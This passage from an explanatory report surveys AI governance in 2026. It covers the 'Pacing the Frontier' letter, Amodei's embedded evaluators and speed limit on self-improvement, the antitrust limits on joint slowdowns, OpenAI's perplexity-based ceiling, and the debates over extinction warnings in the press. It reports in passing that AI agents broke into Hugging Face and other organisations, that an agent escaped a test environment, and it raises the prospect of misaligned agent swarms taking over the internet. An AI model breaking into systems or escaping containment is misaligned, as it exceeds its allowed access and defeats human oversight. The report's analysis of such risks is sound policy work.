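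This reply has force when rivals are close and actually are less careful, but every developer can use it by citing the others as its reason for continuing. Each one that continues also adds a little to the competitive pressure on the rest. The reply also assumes that nobody would take notice of a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas Karnofsky expected most people to see it as crying wolf while the evidence remained unclear. Anthropic's later decision to halt its most advanced models, which Common Dreams reported in December 2026, shows that a company may stop without having promised to, but it can also start again when it likes.

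Williams and Freund see competition as a reason for regulation, and fault Anthropic for not pressing harder for it. Anthropic largely agrees with them about regulation. It writes in its current policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Even without a law, a company could make its pledge harder to escape. It could let an outsider with full access decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would relieve its own staff of the pressure that Karnofsky describes. It could also give up the power to change the rules at short notice. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, and the company need not publish it before the day it takes effect. A six-month delay, or a veto for the trust, would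 prevent a change just before an awkward release. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

For pledges to work, companies would also have to face a penalty for breaking them. American nuclear utilities set up such a system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance, and a federal regulator can shut down a plant if the industry fails to fix its problems. The utilities had a strong motive because they expected another accident at any plant to turn the public against all of them.

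## "Pacing": company staff and chief executives call for slower progress

Voluntary safety policies left every developer free to cite its rivals as a reason to continue. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people at these companies asked for a way to slow down together, which they called pacing. OpenAI had raised a similar idea in May 2023, six days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, backed by an international agency, but no such agreement followed.

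People who favour pacing agree with the moratorium campaign that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to control them, and many would restrict how companies build models as well as how they sell them. They generally want a law eventually, but they want companies to act before there is one. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, combined the two approaches in early September 2026, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026). He wanted AI to advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allowed, with a coordinated slowdown when necessary, and said that voluntary policies might have to become mandatory standards.

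Some legislators also wanted the companies to act first. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could respond. The letter was not meant to replace legislation.

### What the employees asked for

The employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of only a few sentences, on 28 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be "close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone,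 and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down in July 2026. They limited their request to automated AI development, so it would not obviously cover a stronger model that human researchers built in the usual way. The tools would presumably include ways for one company or country to check what another is training, but the signatories did not describe any or propose who should decide when to use the tools. Hadas Gold of CNN nevertheless reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Decoder described a request for the ability to brake, which was closer to the text.

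A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The count reached 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 after that. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

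Almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one company conspicuously missing.

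Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which required nothing of either company. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI wrote that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

Mowshowitz thinks the wording explains why so many people signed. The signatories asked for preparation instead of immediate action, avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the outcome could be. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, signed while saying that he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that there had to be a plan to do it. Someone like Ball could not have signed the 2023 letter, whose signatories asked laboratories to stop within days. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about existential risk, but until the break-in he too opposed forcing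 the laboratories to slow down.

More than a thousand insiders want there to be a way to slow AI development, and many of them evidently expect AI research to speed up soon. Because of the same wording, the signatures don't show how many of them would have chosen to slow it that summer.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress "will still seem fast". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face incident, but just as badly aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

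Amodei rejected a pause in 2023, and he still thinks it made little sense then, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to align later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This is an answer to critics who ask what anyone would do with the time. But it also means waiting is most useful just before models become dangerous, and nobody knows exactly when that will be.

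His first step is to put **embedded evaluators**, outside specialists with nearly the same access as employees, inside each frontier company. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. They should be free to publish their main findings unedited by the company, according to *Шефът на "Антропик"* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports.

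The second step, **democratic coordination**, is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it also binds companies that would not cooperate, he wrote in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

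The third step is **global coordination**, including with China. Amodei describes four levels of ambition: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as AI-assisted bioweapons, joint testing of models before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He thinks a general slowdown or pause is unlikely soon, because governments could not easily verify it and one of them might cheat.

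The four questions from the beginning show how different these steps are:

| | Embedded evaluators | Democratic coordination | Global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts?** | Each company, by admitting outsiders | Companies in democracies, with government help | Governments, including authoritarian ones |
| **Are developers compelled?** | Not at Anthropic, which volunteered; elsewhere only if governments require it | No under a joint standard; yes under a law | Yes, if governments enforce what they agree |
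| **What happens while evidence is missing?** | Development continues while evaluators look for problems | Developers wait if they have reached an agreed limit | It depends on the level, from continued development to a full stop |
| **What ends the restriction?** | The company can withdraw access unless a law forbids it | The companies or regulators who set the limit lift it | Governments change or leave the agreement |

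Embedded evaluation is self-governance with better verification. Democratic coordination could become either self-governance or regulation, and the highest level of global coordination is a moratorium. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that embedded evaluation is a credible signal because Anthropic must spend money and give up secrecy to do it, while the other two steps also bind its competitors.

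Evaluators can discover that a company has broken its promises, but they cannot stop a training run. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside employees, but a bank cannot choose its supervisors or send them away. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative gives the example that METR receives money from a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. According to the same article, Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A direct payment of that size threatens an evaluator's independence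 more than a shared donor does.

Drawing on its access, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's current safety policy can require the company to delay if a model doubles the pace of AI progress, depending on what its competitors are doing. If METR's measure of progress is the same as the policy's, Anthropic is close to that threshold.

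### Agreement on a word

Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. A few days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, not stopping. He also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. He said older policies, such as Anthropic's, had focused on the release of finished models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment.

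Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but he seems to have meant something different. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse, but not from dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as recursive self-improvement or another break-in by an unreleased model.

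Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. In practice, his position was close to Musk's.

David Krueger, who wants a full stop, thinks pacing does too little. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one more slowly helps only if researchers solve the problem in the meantime, and Amodei doesn't guarantee that work will stop if they don't. The technology writer Ed Zitron objects that nobody has said what a "slowdown" means, which was largely true in September. Altman's definition compares actual progress with the progress a company could have made, which no outsider can observe. If AI tools double the speed of research, a company could go a third slower than it could with them and still advance faster than it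 did before it had them.

Other critics accepted the danger but did not think an agreement to slow development was the right response. Il Foglio questioned whether the world needed an agreement on the speed of technology to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured test environment. It preferred certified containment, quick incident reports and full civil liability. Those measures would probably have helped in July, but they would not address Amodei's other concern, that developers may stop understanding systems that AI has largely built.

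Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not think the industry should regulate itself, or that the head of the leading company should decide how fast AI development goes. Like several critics, he noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI may be breaking the law if they agree to slow down together, though Anthropic slowing down alone would be an ordinary business decision. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a pacing agreement looks much like competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

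Good motives are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. An American engineers' society once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. Lawyers for the AI companies could argue that an agreed testing standard is different from a ban on price competition, and courts often tolerate technical standards. An agreement on how fast each company may improve its product would be much harder to defend.

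The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and certain standard-setting bodies, mainly by requiring courts to weigh a project's benefits and by limiting damages if the participants notify the government. Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but customers or excluded competitors could still sue. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the problem in June, after Anthropic discussed a coordinated, verified pause.

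Amodei acknowledged the difficulty and wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" (quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. Sacks thought it looked like a cartel asking for permission. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they were the frontier by any reasonable measure and that product liability already gave them reason to be careful.

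Sacks's challenge has some force against companies that say the danger is urgent. Altman conceded part of it when he said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. But Sacks also suggested that the easiest way for the two companies to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Antitrust law might prohibit such an agreement, yet he was telling them to stop asking for relief from that law.

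Companies can avoid most of the antitrust problem by acting separately and publicly, as Altman did when he copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators. A rival may follow a good example without making an agreement, although a company that promises to slow down only if its competitors do comes closer to making one. A statute would be safer, because if Congress orders every developer to wait, the companies have not conspired with one another. Antitrust law therefore pushes supporters of serious pacing towards regulation, whatever they would otherwise prefer.

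### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026) proposed such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He wanted legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of frontier development.

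Several of these principles would apply before a model reaches any customer. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. This is close to the prior approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the last of the five principles would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

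The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit. Today a company can use a new model to help develop the next one as soon as it is finished. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help improve future frontier models, so that people can study it first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

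A fixed wait matters more as the development cycle gets shorter. If each generation takes a year to build, adding 90 days lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If AI shortened the work to a month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit models that help build their successors to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

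But the wait does not limit how much better each generation can be, and researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. A regulator would also have to decide which models are new and powerful enough to trigger the wait. Otherwise a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements. Embedded evaluators would be valuable because only someone inside the laboratory could see which model was doing the research.

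Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by then. According to Reuters, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and paused the general release of new frontier models. The measures Amodei announced were narrower than a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models, which is how Common Dreams later described them.

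Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He did not adopt the 60 days he recommends for everyone. That is consistent with his argument that competition limits what one company can do, but it also lets Anthropic choose its own exception.

### A ceiling relative to people

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.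 At the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

To locate the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, while scores on a particular exam can jump or reach their maximum.

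It is much less useful as a legal limit. Pachocki, who had proposed the idea on 22 November, admitted that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its own internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much more intelligent than a person a model is, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

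They did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. It is vaguer than OpenAI's 2023 suggestion, which at least included an international inspectorate. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two texts of 30 November is that Amodei would leave the decision to the law and OpenAI to an agreement among laboratories. But OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules in September, so it may have left the government's part for later.

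| | Done or promised | Only urged |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic has admitted METR's researchers; OpenAI has promised similar access | A law requiring evaluators at every frontier company |
| **New models that do AI research** | Anthropic waits 14 days | A law imposing 60 to 90 days |
| **Training and release** | Anthropic has delayed one model's pretraining and paused general releases of new frontier models; OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | Legal safety thresholds, and official power to block training |
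| **Limits on superintelligence** | OpenAI will publish its perplexity over time | Shared thresholds, and a ceiling relative to human intelligence |

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make that commitment. Unlike a 14-day wait, the commitment includes no test for whether someone has broken it.

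Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that his own bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei was also asking for a law, so they disagree over whether it should slow companies down or stop them. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam criticized Amodei from the other side, complaining that he had thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. Le Pogam also expected rules suited to companies with many lawyers to help incumbents keep out new competitors.

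Competitors have not visibly slowed down. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the September proposal, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will follow.

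## Press coverage of extinction warnings, and the charges of distraction and self-interest

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development, but CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow it. Reporters had also simplified the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation. Much of the coverage turned it into a warning by thousands of experts that AI might wipe out humanity. Critics accused the letter's supporters of distracting the public from harms that AI was already causing, and of advertising the industry's products.

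### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked the less famous signatories what they believed. The two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people.

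Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Only "a few" shared its focus on extinction, though Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Another signatory had not read all of it. By contrast, the software engineer James Koppel argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity.

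They all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to wait, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought nothing else could have attracted so much press coverage.

Many of their worries were about systems already on sale. They mentioned convincing falsehoods, criminals who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, and people who grow attached to chatbots. Most brought up job losses. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for people who moderate online content in poor countries. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most states.

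The study was a small paper for an MIT course, without peer review, and only about a quarter of the emails were answered. It cannot show what most of the letter's 50,000 signatories thought. But the people it covered were among the early expert signatories who gave the letter its credibility, and reporters had little reason to treat each signature as a prediction of extinction. Wired later reported, as MIT News notes, that relatively few of the people in the study saw AI as a looming threat to humanity.

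### A warning without a policy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence calling for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center avoided disagreement over remedies by leaving them out. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

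DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He told The New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

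In Entman's terms, the sentence defined a problem but named no cause or remedy, which made it easy to sign. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. But the lack of a stated remedy also left reporters and politicians free to supply their own.

Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* described the statement as an echo of the call for a moratorium. Altman had proposed licences to the Senate two weeks earlier and an international agency six days after that, but the comparison could easily have led readers to think he now wanted to stop training new models.

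Politicians used the warning to support policies they were already planning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September 2023 while promoting the EU's AI Act and an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. In November, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test models. PauseAI's supporters could cite the same warning in favour of a halt. Each of them still needed to argue that the danger justified their particular policy, because the warning, signed by 350 people, did not make that argument.

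### The distraction charge

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that large language models string plausible words together without understanding them. The pause letter cited the paper as evidence, and the paper's authors replied three days after the letter appeared. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

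DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by co-author Timnit Gebru, published the reply on its website. The reply named three present harms: companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. Its authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They blamed this fearmongering on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

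They also objected that describing AI systems as powerful minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say. They rejected the assumption that ever larger models were inevitable and that society could choose only how fast to build them.

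The critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms was too strong, since the letter mentioned propaganda and job losses. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews showed that many signatories shared the critics' concerns. The two sides disagreed mainly over what the public should hear about first.

The charge of distraction is easier to test if one separates its premises:

1. The public, the press, legislators and funders can attend to only a limited number of AI problems.
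2. Extinction warnings take attention that present harms would otherwise receive.
3. Problems that receive less attention are less likely to get laws, enforcement and money.
4. Present harms are certain, while extinction is speculative, so the loss is not worth the gain.

**Conclusion:** Extinction warnings do more harm than good, and the press should stop amplifying them.

People who fear extinction reject the fourth premise. Even a modest chance of everyone dying could outweigh harms that are certain but limited, and anyone who thinks the chance is high can argue that the focus on present harms is the real distraction. Bristow and colleagues report that such people worry that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The second premise, which matters to both sides, is a factual claim that researchers can test.

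In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the charge differently, as a claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate the policy debate, and drawing companies and politicians towards future risks. They answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment need not distract anyone, because some of it could pay for work on current problems. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the result. The objection about cause and effect is still sound, because investment and fear could both have risen after ChatGPT without one causing the other.

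### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the second premise as it applies to the public. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, balanced for political ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

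Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions to read like those in The New York Times.

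Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. They increased participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction charge were right about ordinary readers, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The estimated changes were:

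| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| **Capability** | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| **Capability** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood** | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| **Likelihood** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact** | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| **Impact** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

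A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were true, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero.

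The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. This drop is larger than any of the increases in the table, but it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. The most reasonable interpretation is that a few headlines about extinction make people more worried about it but have little consistent effect on their other worries about AI.

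In the third study, participants in every group also rated immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability. These groups included people who had just seen five headlines about the end of humanity.

### Newsrooms and legislatures

These experiments cannot show what happens in a newsroom or a parliament. Participants can rate every danger highly, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page, and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on facial recognition. The participants also read the headlines only once, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage.

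Hoes kept her conclusion suitably limited, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", according to the University of Zurich. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, is more careful. It counts the result as evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

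The available evidence on legislators is mixed. SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, got most of the national attention, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the month before the veto, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, which addressed present harms such as sexual deepfakes and digital copies of performers. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination and many ordinary uses of AI as well as systemic risk.

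The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. The British government organised it around the dangers of frontier models, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. A summit can include only so many people, so attention to one subject can displace another. But nobody knows whether the government would have held a summit on workplace surveillance if it had not been worried about frontier models.

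### What newspapers printed

Researchers who have counted newspaper articles generally find less about extinction than the argument over it would suggest. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. Three academics then recorded whether each article's core argument involved risk and, if so, what kind.

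Eleven articles were mainly about long-term risk, which included hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 were about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, and 32 had no core argument about risk. The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage of extinction was crowding out everything else.

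Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, people from industry wrote one, and the two groups co-wrote two. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none, and neither did computer scientists, who preferred to write about short-term risks. One mathematician was responsible for four of the articles. The group of authors was small even though the national media sometimes consult Max Tegmark, the Swedish physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute.

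The counts have limits. Bruinsma and colleagues divided the articles among the three coders, so they could not check how often two coders would classify the same article the same way. Opinion pages also differ from news pages, where the pause letter had its greatest impact. Finally, a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short column inside the paper.

Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined 91 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, 71 from Canada's The Globe and Mail and 20 from The Economist. She found 55 that touched on education and looked for four themes in them:

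- 27 dwelt on the overwhelming scope of what AI could do.
- 19 expressed vulnerability, fear or existential risk.
- 18 discussed coming job losses.
- 6 described AI as if it were human.

Fear was common, though less so than amazement. The second theme combines extinction with other fears, so at most 19 of the 55 articles discussed extinction. Pedersen's search ended on 20 May 2023, ten days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

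Bruinsma and colleagues summarise other studies that help to explain the pattern. Nguyen found that 47 per cent of mainly American articles about AI explicitly discussed risks, such as cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of generative AI rose in bursts around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. An open letter signed by famous people can start such a burst, so extinction may dominate the news for a week and still make up a small part of a year's coverage. Dandurand and colleagues thought the Canadian press was reluctant to cover controversies over AI at all, partly because journalists were in a weak position against technical experts.

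The Swedish and Canadian counts end in 2023, and anyone counting coverage from 2026 would have a new problem classifying it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, reporters covered both a crime against a real company and evidence about a future loss of control. Bruinsma and colleagues' coders would have had to put that story under either short-term or long-term risk, although it belongs under both.

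### The self-interest charge

On the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Suspicion is natural when the people issuing a warning also sell the product. This suspicion combines three claims about how companies benefit, each of which needs different evidence.

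Warning that an AI system might destroy civilisation can help to sell it, because the warning implies that the system is powerful. Some critics call this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

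Bender's objection was more persuasive in 2023, when the most capable chatbots could do little without a person typing the next instruction. Since then, AI agents have broken into several organisations, so the warnings are harder to dismiss as exaggeration. A company may still profit from publicity about such abilities, but it also has to explain them to customers, insurers and the police.

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry.

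Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, according to figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite. Investors had enough reason to be interested without warnings about extinction. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, and investors could see how quickly people were taking up ChatGPT.

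The claim is more plausible over a longer period. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists promoted advanced AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, and companies began building it. OpenAI's founders presented the company in 2015 as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to others, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety. Concern about the danger therefore brought money and talented people into the race. This is a serious criticism of the movement's effects, even if everyone involved was sincere.

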